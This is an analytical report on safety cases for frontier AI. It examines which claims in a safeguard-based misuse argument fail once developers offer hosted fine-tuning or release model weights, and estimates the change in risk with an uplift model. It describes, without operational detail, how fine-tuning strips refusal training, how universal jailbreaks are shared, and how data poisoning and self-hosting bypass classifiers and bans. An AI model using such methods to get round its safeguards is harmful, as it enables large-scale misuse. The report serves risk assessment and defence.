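# How fine-tuning access and weight release affect safety arguments based on safeguards

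## What does a safety argument based on safeguards claim?

A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and aerospace, defence and car makers later adopted it. Since about 2024, researchers and developers have been trying to adapt it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these models could help a person carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon. A developer who wants to offer such a model usually relies on safeguards to argue that it is safe enough. Safeguards are measures that keep users from the harmful abilities. The model refuses harmful requests, filters screen its inputs and outputs, and staff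 watch for abuse and close accounts. But some developers also let customers retrain a model for their own purposes, or hand over the model itself, and both practices can remove safeguards the safety case depends on.

### The four parts of a safety case

For much of the twentieth century, developers showed that a plant or vehicle was safe by showing that its design followed the rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes the alternative that emerged, in which reviewers treat a system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, and the developer chooses how to do so.

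They divide the resulting document into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", typically as a limit on risk. The arguments break these objectives into smaller claims that, if all true, imply that the system meets them. Evidence such as test results and expert surveys supports the smallest claims. The scope specifies the system, access and conditions that the document covers.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an assistant that a developer plans to offer to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the assistant causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model falls short of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes the developer's own capability tests, a consultation with experts on where to set the thresholds, and a report from outside testers. The scope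 covers how the model was built and specifies that users will reach it only over the internet and that an automated monitor will flag suspected violations to a member of staff. It also allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus a set amount of extra training. The developer has to write a new safety case if those margins are exceeded.

The entry about access is one line in the sketch, but Buhl and colleagues want developers to be exact about it. Developers should state in the scope whether they will release the model's weights, and which later changes, including fine-tuning after launch and wider access, would require an updated case.

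In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the UK government's AI Security Institute, concede that they do not yet know how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe. Most published examples are sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that the AI sketches mostly justify a finished model on the day of its release, whereas engineers in other fields maintain a safety case from the first design work until the system is retired. This matters because a developer can widen access to a model long after release.

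### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer's simplest safety argument is that the model is not capable enough to help with a dangerous use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument and requires that the model be unable to cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To show this, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) works out what a malicious user could attempt if the developer had published the model without restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer tests that any model capable of the real thing ought to pass, trains the model on them, and checks that it still fails. The weakness of this method is that the red team will not think of every strategy or build the best possible supporting software, so the developer has to argue that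 the team came close enough to what real attackers would manage.

Since the test already supposes an unrestricted and retrained model, an inability argument that meets this standard holds whoever gets access.

The safeguard argument is that users cannot get the model to cause harm, even though it is capable of it. In the scheme of Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, this is mostly a "control" argument because it depends on restrictions around the model. But refusals are closer to what the scheme calls trustworthiness, where a model behaves well even though it could behave badly.

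Developers move from the first argument to the second because they have to. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a model's lack of capability as the core argument that it doesn't need stronger protections, and requires explicit mitigations once a model has dangerous capabilities. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of reaching its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic had applied a stricter tier of protections to a new release.

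Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, quote both companies and write out a safeguard argument from end to end. Their hypothetical developer offers an assistant through an API, an interface by which customers' software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers. Capability tests have shown that the pre-mitigation model, a version that answers every request, gives meaningful help with some route to large-scale harm. That rules out an inability argument. The developer instead defends a claim about the safeguarded assistant, which comes down to an inequality:

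*expected harm with the assistant on offer − expected harm without it ≤ T*

The left side is the assistant's uplift, and T is the most the developer will tolerate. To estimate the uplift, a red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes, which is called the evasion cost. Another model converts the evasion cost into expected harm by estimating how many would-be attackers would put in that much time and how far they would get.

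The inequality is only as reliable as the claims it depends on. The red team must be more competent on average than the novices the developer is worried about. The tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones. If risk starts to rise, the developer must be able to correct the deployment in time, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues use one month as a placeholder for that deadline. The safeguards must also stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available. Much of this concerns what the provider can do and has little to do with how capable the model is.

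### Where the safeguards sit

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. They are stored in files that a person can copy like any others, and anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, which changes the weights so that the model's answers become more like the examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to get better contract drafts, and a hospital might do it to get medical notes in its own format.

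Developers use the same kind of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The refusal behavior is therefore stored in the model's weights, along with the abilities it is meant to restrict, and further training can weaken it.

The other safeguards in the example case run on the provider's servers or in its account system, and they work because each request has to pass through those systems. An input classifier, a separate program that judges whether a request is harmful, checks each message before it reaches the assistant. An output classifier then checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Both classifiers log what they block. The provider suspends, then warns, then bans a user who keeps making suspicious requests, and staff report the worst cases to the police. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to come back under another name.

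Patching changes both the assistant's weights and the safeguards outside them. When someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse, the developer adds it to the training data for both the assistant and the classifiers. In the example, the developer updates both every 24 hours. The change to the assistant's weights protects people only because all users share the provider's current copy, and a person running last month's copy at home never receives it.

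A safety argument based on safeguards also assumes that nobody outside the developer has the weights, though this condition is often not listed among the safeguards. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give it as an example of an assumption that a developer should justify before turning to how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights, whether they stole them or received them legitimately, can bypass the developer's filters entirely. A developer may publish a good filter with the weights, but anyone who holds the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

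### Four levels of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven options for model access, from letting no outsider use the model to publishing it with all its code and training data. The differences that matter for safeguards are who can change the weights and whose computers run the model. Four levels of access cover most cases.

| Level of access | What the user can change | What the provider can still see, stop or withdraw |
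|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | The requests only | Sees requests and answers; can block them, ban the user, patch the model or withdraw it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The weights of a customer's version, through training examples sent to the provider | All of the above, plus the training examples; can refuse a training job or delete the tuned version |
| Weights given to selected parties | The weights, and all the software around them | Knows who received a copy and can hold them to a contract; cannot watch their use or be sure of getting every copy back |
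| Public weights | The same, for anyone with a copy | Can stop distributing the model and publish a corrected version; has no hold on existing copies |

With hosted fine-tuning, customers order the training, but the provider runs it and keeps the weights. The customer can alter the safeguard inside the weights, while the provider's classifiers, logs and bans remain in place. Experiments are needed to determine whether these remaining safeguards still work on a model that a customer has retrained.

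A developer that gives weights to selected parties relies on trust instead of technical control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes verified-access programmes that would let only credentialed researchers download the most capable models. The recipients can remove every safeguard, so the provider depends on having chosen them carefully and on their having something to lose. A developer would then have to justify claims like the example given by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Casper and colleagues see such gated access as a useful stage before open release, because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans.

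*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts (monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, discontinue the model) and notes that the developer can do none of these things with downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to illustrate the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites that host the files can take them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, though a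 determined one can still find a copy that somebody kept.

Even when weights are public, running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. For that reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But once one such actor has removed a model's safeguards, it can share the altered version with others, who then don't have to remove them themselves.

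### When the context changes

When a system or its surroundings change, engineers should carry out a change impact analysis, which identifies the claims and evidence in the safety case that the change affects and what the developer must redo. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that a new design, a new way of operating or a new environment can each invalidate evidence, and that the effect may not be obvious. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that automates some of this work by marking each element of a case for revision, rechecking or reuse. Engineers missed an effect of this kind before the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. ESA's *Ariane 501*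 (1996) reports that both of the rocket's inertial reference systems, which track its motion, had failed at the same moment. They were running an alignment routine written for the previous rocket, Ariane 4, where it had caused no trouble. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, which pushed one of the routine's internal values far beyond what its designers had expected.

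A developer might argue that an assistant is safe behind an API and support this with red-team results. If it later lets customers fine-tune the assistant, or publishes the weights, and cites the same results, it is applying an argument made for one level of access to another. This leaves open how much of the argument still holds.

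## Which claims in the argument fail when access is opened?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues, contains the fullest published safeguard argument, which is written for an assistant behind an API. It lists numbered claims with the evidence for each, so a reader can check whether each claim still holds if the developer starts offering hosted fine-tuning or publishes the weights.

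### The claim tree

The top-level claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of large-scale harm above the threshold T. Three claims support it. C1 is that the assistant could raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm, called the pathway. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. C2 is that the risk through the pathway stays below T if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures. C3 is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is on offer.

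Most of the detail is under C2. The developer commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within one month (C2.1), argues that its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead (C2.2), and reports that this estimate is below T (C2.3). Further claims under C2.2 cover how the developer ran its tests and how it turned the results into a level of risk. Claims are numbered by what they support, so C2.2.1.3 supports C2.2.1, which supports C2.2.

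### False claims and unsupported claims

A change in access can make a claim false, or it can remove the reason for believing the claim without settling whether it is true. If an engineer tests a lift with eight passengers and the owner then lets in ten, the lift may well carry them, but the test no longer shows that it will.

In safety engineering, a defeater is information that casts doubt on part of a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and checking safety cases, separates "undercutting" defeaters, where the evidence is too weak for the confidence the claim needs, from "rebutting" defeaters, where evidence contradicts the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. It marks a claim as unsupported or false, depending on which kind of defeater reviewers uphold, and an unsupported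 claim leaves every claim that depends on it unsupported too. A claim also stays unsupported while a doubt about it is unresolved, so a developer cannot keep the claim by declining to investigate the doubt.

*Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording such doubts, lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim as one ground for a defeater. Opening access creates such a mismatch because the developer in the example gathered its evidence while the model was behind an API.

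C0 can still be true if a claim low in the tree is false. With the safeguards gone, the risk might still be below T because few people want to do this kind of harm, or because the model adds little to what they could do without it. But the developer can no longer use this argument to show that the risk is low.

Applied to the example, the distinction gives the following results. A claim "survives" if both the claim and its evidence carry over.

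| Claim | With hosted fine-tuning | With public weights |
|---|---|---|
| C1: only help to novices on one pathway could push the risk above T | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| C2.1: the developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Survives | False |
| C2.2.1.2: the test requests are representative of what misusers would ask | Survives | Unsupported |
| C2.2.1.3: the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Unsupported; false for versions with weakened refusals | False |
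| C2.2.1.4: the red team is more competent than novices and as well equipped | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| C2.2.1.5: the model behaves in use as it did in the tests | Unsupported | False for altered copies |
| C2.2.2: the developer has a cautious estimate of the time that bans cost a misuser | Survives for the cost of each ban | False |
| C2.2.3: the estimate of current risk is cautious | Unsupported | Unsupported |
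| C2.2.4: the forecast covers a sudden failure of all safeguards | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| C2.3: the forecast risk is below T | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| C3: the safeguards stay in place | False for refusals; survives for safeguards on the provider's servers | False |

### Which safeguards remain at each level of access

Many of these results depend on which safeguards are still running. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts safeguards into four types: model, system, access and maintenance. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* gives safety training as an example of a model safeguard and real-time monitors as an example of safeguards in the system around the model. Access safeguards, as defined in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, keep dangerous users out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective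 over time.

AISI considers system, access and maintenance safeguards "largely infeasible" once weights are public. It says safeguards in the model also become much harder to maintain, partly because users can design attacks with a full view of how the model works. It treats fine-tuning through an API differently, as another form of access to a hosted system that the host has to defend.

The table below compares the safeguards in the example case, plus one that hosted fine-tuning adds, across the four levels of access.

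| Safeguard | API only | Hosted fine-tuning | Weights given to selected parties | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (model) | In force, though a jailbreak may get round it | A customer's training can weaken it | Recipients can remove it | Anyone with a copy can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers (system) | Check every request | Still check every request | Run only if the recipient keeps them on | Run only if the user keeps them on |
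| Identity checks (access) | Cover every account | Cover every account | Cover the handover of the weights | None that the developer can enforce |
| Bans and reports to the police (access) | In force | In force | Provider can withhold later versions | No accounts to ban |
| Payments for reported jailbreaks (maintenance) | Reveal holes that the developer can close | The same, if the scheme covers tuned versions | Reveal holes that recipients may or may not close | Reveal holes that stay open in existing copies |
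| Daily patching (maintenance) | Reaches every user | Classifier fixes reach everyone; fixes to the weights may miss tuned versions | Reaches recipients who install it | Reaches users who choose the new version |
| Screening of training data | Not needed | Provider can reject a customer's examples | None | None |

Screening of fine-tuning data is a new safeguard that the example developer never tested. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), the customer usually sends pairs of example inputs and outputs, and the provider runs classifiers over them before training and rejects the whole dataset if the classifiers flag too much of it. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) says that providers may also serve the fine-tuned model behind content filters, but disputes that these measures are enough.

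*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects to treating open weights as a special case. It argues that the weakness lies in fine-tuning, which most commercial providers also offer, so a rule against publishing weights would not solve the main problem. The objection holds for refusal training, which a user can weaken at every access level except the plain API, but not for classifiers, bans and patches, which the provider still operates under hosted fine-tuning and loses when it publishes the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that customers can remove safety training from hosted models too, but notes that doing so is far cheaper with public weights, and that nobody can reverse it.

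### Keeping safeguards in place and correcting mistakes

The developer supports C3 with its own procedures and with the claim that no actor outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This claim is reasonable when the model is behind an API. A user may get around a safeguard with a clever prompt, but removing it would require breaking into the developer's systems.

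Hosted fine-tuning makes the statement false for refusals, because a customer who orders training can weaken them, sometimes unintentionally. But the customer cannot turn off the classifiers or delete the logs. In the example, C3 covers all the safeguards together, and a developer that opens fine-tuning would do better to split it. The developer has to give up the claim that refusals stay unchanged in every customer's version, but it can keep the claim that the safeguards on its own servers will go on running.

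With public weights, C3 is false as a whole. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and that the concern is the highly motivated few. That might affect an estimate of the resulting harm, but C3 still fails because the developer's evidence has to rule out removal by anyone, and one person who removes the safeguards can pass the altered model on. C3 also covers "the duration of the deployment", and the developer cannot choose when a deployment of public weights ends.

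If the developer gives the weights only to selected parties, C3 becomes a claim about those parties. It holds if they all leave the safeguards on and none of them lets a copy leak, and the developer would need evidence for both.

The failure of C3 does not refute C2, because C2 covers only the situation in which safeguards stay in place. A developer could publish the weights and still truthfully assert C2, but the claim would no longer apply to the model people were using.

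C2.1, the one-month correction, depends on what the developer can do once it finds a problem. In the example, the developer keeps testing after launch, and its red team keeps looking for new jailbreaks, including ones for sale on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. Clymer and colleagues defend the one-month limit with a simulation in which the risk takes about three months to exceed T after all safeguards fail.

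A provider of hosted fine-tuning can still tighten the classifiers, stop accepting training jobs and delete a customer's version, so C2.1 still holds, though it takes more work. Each customer's version has its own weights, so a fix to the shared assistant does not reach versions trained from an earlier copy. The provider has to retrain or retire those. The red team also has to test the tuned versions, or the developer will not learn in time that the risk is rising.

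Publishing the weights makes C2.1 false. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists halting downloads and offering a safer replacement as ways to limit a harmful model's spread, but these measures only reduce the number of new users. They do not bring the risk from existing copies back below T within a month, as C2.1 requires. The developer could keep testing and learn that its model had become dangerous, but it would have no means of acting on the result. This is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts so much emphasis on what a developer does before release.

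### Whether the old test results still apply

To apply the results of a red-team exercise to real users, the developer has to show that the exercise resembled real use. Under C2.2.1.3, it claims that the safeguards in the test were a conservative proxy for the deployed ones. The only difference was that, during the test, patching also ran after every three successful requests rather than only in the daily update. Experts judged that this did not make the safeguards look stronger than they were, because a novice would gain nothing from more than three successful requests a day.

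A new set of weights is a much larger change than that adjustment. If a customer's training has weakened the refusals, the safeguards in the test were stronger than the ones in use, and C2.2.1.3 is false for that version. For other versions, the claim is unsupported until the developer tests them. The developer can restore the claim by rerunning the exercise on tuned versions, or on a version with no refusals, behind the classifiers that customers would face. No comparable rerun is available for public weights, because users can switch the safeguards off and any test with them on overstates how much they hinder those users.

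C2.2.1.4 concerns the people doing the testing. Clymer and colleagues require that red-team members have at least as much access to the safeguards and the underlying model as novices will have. In the API exercise, the team may submit any input, use other AI models and spend money on jailbreaks, but it cannot retrain the assistant. Opening fine-tuning gives customers a tool that the red team lacked, which makes one item of evidence for C2.2.1.4 false. The claim itself may still be true, since a specialist working only with prompts may get further than a novice with a fine-tuning account, but the old exercise cannot establish whether it is.

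Opening access also weakens the case for relying on tests of a model's abilities, which can miss abilities that an attacker would find. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests that a developer can more easily justify relying on these tests when evaluators have something attackers do not, such as fine-tuning access or a version without safety training. That advantage depends on keeping the weights secure, and a developer that opens fine-tuning or publishes the weights loses part or all of it.

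A developer could repair C2.2.1.4 for public weights by giving the red team the weights too. AISI recommends audits with this kind of full access, because auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess what happens when someone modifies the model. But a team with the weights would soon remove the safeguards, and its results would measure the effort of removing them once. Later users could avoid even that effort by downloading the altered copy. The repair would therefore restore the claim about the test but show that the safeguards no longer require the effort the developer's argument relies on.

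Opening access also undermines C2.2.1.5, the claim that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. One threat to this claim is data poisoning, in which someone slips examples into the training data to change what the model does. The example developer dismisses this threat, arguing that nobody in a position to poison the model would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. With hosted fine-tuning, the novice can supply the training data, so that argument no longer holds and the claim is unsupported for tuned versions. With public weights, the claim is false for every copy whose refusals someone has removed.

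Hosted fine-tuning does less to weaken the claim that the requests in the test set reflect what a novice needs to know at each stage of the pathway (C2.2.1.2), because those needs do not depend on how the novice reaches the model. Experts would have to reassess the claim for public weights, because better-funded groups with different questions can use them too.

The estimate for account bans (C2.2.2) comes from a separate exercise, in which a second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban anyone, but tells red-team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their scores. The measured time still applies to hosted fine-tuning, but the number of bans may not, because the classifiers might flag a fine-tuned model's answers less often. The developer therefore has to count bans again in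 the main test. Someone running the model on their own hardware has no account to lose, so bans cause no delay, and any time the developer adds for them overstates how well its safeguards work.

### Fine-tuning can add ability

So far, the worst outcome has been that users reach the pre-mitigation model, which answers everything. The example assumes that nothing worse can happen. Its forecast for every safeguard failing at once (C2.2.4) assumes the assistant would behave like the pre-mitigation model, whose abilities the developer has already measured.

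Fine-tuning can make a model more capable in dangerous fields than it was before safeguards were added. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a malicious actor might train OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Anti-refusal training makes the model comply with dangerous requests, which produces roughly the pre-mitigation model. Domain-specific training goes further by improving the model's performance in a field such as biology or cyberattack. Even honest training in general scientific or security skills may improve dangerous ones.

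Customers can also make a model more capable through hosted fine-tuning. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* gives the example of GPT-4o, which reached a leading score on a software engineering benchmark after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations.

It is uncertain how much fine-tuning raises a model's maximum dangerous capability. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, its biology scores rose substantially, but most of the gain came from removing refusals and training it to use a web browser. In cybersecurity, its scores on the hardest set of hacking puzzles changed by no more than the margin of error. The pre-mitigation version of that model was therefore a fairly good guide to the worst case in cybersecurity, but a poorer one in biology, where browsing helped. Wallace and colleagues warn that they used little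 training data and simple supporting software, so a better-equipped attacker might achieve larger gains.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release does not necessarily limit what the model can do afterward. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. A test of the model as released could therefore understate what a user might train it to do.

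C2.2.4 is therefore unsupported at both levels of access. Public weights also require a longer forecast. The forecast in the example covers only a little more than a month because the developer can intervene at the end of the month. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer has that option, so the forecast has to cover every later year in which someone might hold a copy, and any training methods that appear in the meantime.

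The same facts weaken C1, which confines the danger to novices on one pathway. The experts who supported it were judging test results for the model as the developer built it. Someone with other skills and more money could train the model for a different pathway. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, while the novice in the example has $30,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so a release could weaken the safety case for a different product. None of this shows that a second pathway would push the risk above T, but C1 is unsupported until the developer tests for one.

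The remaining claims, C2.2.3 and C2.3, are unsupported until the developer has new figures. C2.2.3 estimates current risk using evasion costs from the old exercise, and C2.3 relies on that estimate to conclude that risk is below T.

### Whether the whole case is void

Once the weights are public, a safeguard argument is nearly void. C3, C2.1 and C2.2.1.3 are all false because users control their own copies, so further testing would not help. C0 might still be true, but the developer would need another kind of argument for it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* names two: an inability argument, and an argument that society has become resilient enough to withstand the misuse.

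Under hosted fine-tuning, the developer loses the claim that refusals stay in place, but most of the other damaged claims only lack evidence that it could collect, so "void" is too strong. It can let its red team fine-tune the model, test the resulting versions behind the live classifiers, and measure what customers' training adds to the model's abilities. Its response procedures, its set of harmful requests and its figures on how much a ban burdens a user remain useful. Until the developer collects the missing evidence, C0 is unsupported.

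New evidence would also have to be strong, because small doubts add up when every claim has to hold. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each, assuming the components are independent (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). On the same assumption, a developer that was 95% sure of each of seven repaired claims could be only about 70% sure that all of them held.

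## How much does the estimated risk change?

When a claim in a safety case fails, the developer learns that its argument has a gap, but not how much more harm to expect. The uplift model in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues offers a way to estimate this. It is a short set of equations that converts evasion cost into expected harm per year, so entering other evasion costs gives a rough idea of how hosted fine-tuning or public weights would change that harm.

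How much the estimated risk changes depends heavily on how often a misuser has to spend effort evading the safeguards. When the provider runs the assistant, the misuser may have to do so for every request. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals once, use the altered copy for every later request, and pass it on to others.

### The uplift model

The uplift model also uses the pre-mitigation assistant to compare the risk with and without the safeguarded assistant. An "attempt" is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

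| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | Probability density of the time t that a misuser puts into an attempt | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Experts on the threat |
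| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the pre-mitigation assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a misuser makes per unit of time with the pre-mitigation assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red-team exercise |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant | Equation 4 |

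To estimate E(r), the developer grades each answer the red team obtains on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the pre-mitigation answer). The developer plots each red team member's successful requests against the time spent, then combines and extends the curves. E(r) is a random variable because some people find vulnerabilities faster than others.

The first equation defines uplift, U, as the difference between two yearly risks:

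(1) U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

(2) R(none) = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) f(t) dt

(3) R(post) = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over the amounts of time people put in. Equation 2 as printed in the paper has p_pre in place of p_none. This looks like a slip, because the paper defines p_none as the chance of success with no assistant, and using p_pre would count the assistant's help in the baseline.

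The last equation brings in the safeguards:

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With the pre-mitigation assistant, a misuser needs time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, getting equally far takes an extra time E(r), spent on evasion. The safeguards therefore reduce risk only by delaying misusers, many of whom stop before they have got far enough.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind these equations. They assume that success takes at least two weeks, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, and that attempts are independent of each other. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, that misusers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that misusers gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day. They concede that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer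 can make all of them conservative.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. People make 10 attempts a year, and the time they spend on each is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 weeks, so many give up early and a few persist for months. An attempt lasting t weeks has a 0.001t chance of success without the assistant and 0.01t with the pre-mitigation assistant. A misuser makes 10 requests a week, and the developer will tolerate an uplift of 0.3D a year.

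Because the chance of success rises in proportion to time, its average is the weekly rate times 10 weeks. (The line for the pre-mitigation assistant passes 100% after 100 weeks, but fewer than one attempt in 20,000 lasts that long. The example also counts attempts shorter than two weeks, which the formal definition leaves out.)

Without the assistant, the yearly risk is 10 × D × 0.001 × 10 = 0.1D. With the pre-mitigation assistant, it is 10 × D × 0.01 × 10 = 1.0D, so the uplift with no safeguards is 0.9D.

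Suppose the model stays behind the API and evading the safeguards takes 0.4 week per request. The 10 requests that would otherwise fit into one week then need another 10 × 0.4 = 4 weeks of evasion, so a week's progress takes five weeks. Equation 4 gives p_post(t) = p_pre(t/5) = 0.002t. The risk is 10 × D × 0.002 × 10 = 0.2D and the uplift is 0.1D, well under the threshold. With equation 2 as printed, the uplift would be 0.2D − 1.0D = −0.8D, as if offering the assistant prevented most of the harm.

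**With hosted fine-tuning**, suppose a customer's training has weakened the refusals and evasion takes only 0.1 week per request. Ten requests add one week, so a week's progress takes two weeks. This gives p_post(t) = 0.005t, a risk of 0.5D and an uplift of 0.4D, which is over the threshold.

**With public weights**, suppose the misuser removes the refusals only once, which takes 0.1 week. Then p_post(t) is zero for the first 0.1 week and 0.01(t − 0.1) after that. The time left for useful work, averaged over all attempts, is 10 × e^(−0.01) ≈ 9.9 weeks. The risk is about 0.99D and the uplift is about 0.89D.

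| Access | Evasion cost | Yearly risk | Uplift | Under 0.3D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 0.4 week per request | 0.2D | 0.1D | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | 0.1 week per request | 0.5D | 0.4D | No |
| Public weights | 0.1 week once | 0.99D | 0.89D | No |
| No safeguards | None | 1.0D | 0.9D | No |

Evading the safeguards takes 0.1 week for both the hosted and public versions. Having to spend that time on every request halves the risk of the pre-mitigation assistant, while having to spend it only once lowers that risk by about 1%.

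The uplift depends on how long removal takes. If each misuser needs c weeks to remove the refusals from public weights, the uplift is e^(−c/10) × D − 0.1D. For the uplift to fall to 0.3D, c has to be 10 × ln 2.5, or about 9.2 weeks, which is 92 times the original figure. The hosted provider can reduce the uplift to exactly 0.3D with a much smaller improvement, by raising the time needed per request from 0.1 to 0.15 week (about one day).

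Even the 9.2 weeks would help only if every misuser had to do the work alone. Once somebody posts a copy with the safeguards removed, everyone else only has to find and download it, and the uplift returns to about 0.9D, however long the first removal took.

### Jailbreaks can also be shared

A misuser behind an API does not always have to work around the safeguards again for each request. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an automatic way to rewrite any question so that the assistant answers as it would without restrictions. Finding one may take a long time, but the finder can then reuse and share it, much like an altered copy of the weights.

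Patching forces the novice to keep finding new jailbreaks. If the developer patches daily, each jailbreak may yield only a few useful answers before it stops working. If the developer doesn't notice the jailbreak or can't fix it, E(r) stops growing and the uplift from the hosted assistant approaches the uplift from public weights.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a reusable universal jailbreak for different models and kinds of harm. It rates safeguards as weak if the cost is below $500 and strong if it is above $5,000. When no tested candidate was universal, it estimates with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. That minimum is within the novice's $30,000 budget in the example safety case. But it covers only the search, and a developer using the uplift model would also need to know how long the jailbreak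 would work before patching stopped it.

### How long the developer has to respond

Clymer and colleagues also use the uplift model to simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. The simulation spreads the start dates of attempts evenly over time. Until the jailbreak appears, each attempt's chance of success rises at the slow rate that the safeguards allow. After that, it rises at the pre-mitigation rate from the level it has already reached. The simulation adds up the expected successes for each day and converts them into a yearly rate of harm.

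Averaged over many runs, the risk is level before the jailbreak, climbs afterward, and levels off again at a higher value. It climbs gradually because people whose attempts were already under way did part of the work while the safeguards still worked. With the parameters in the paper, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

The three-month figure depends on those parameters. Clymer and colleagues warn that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

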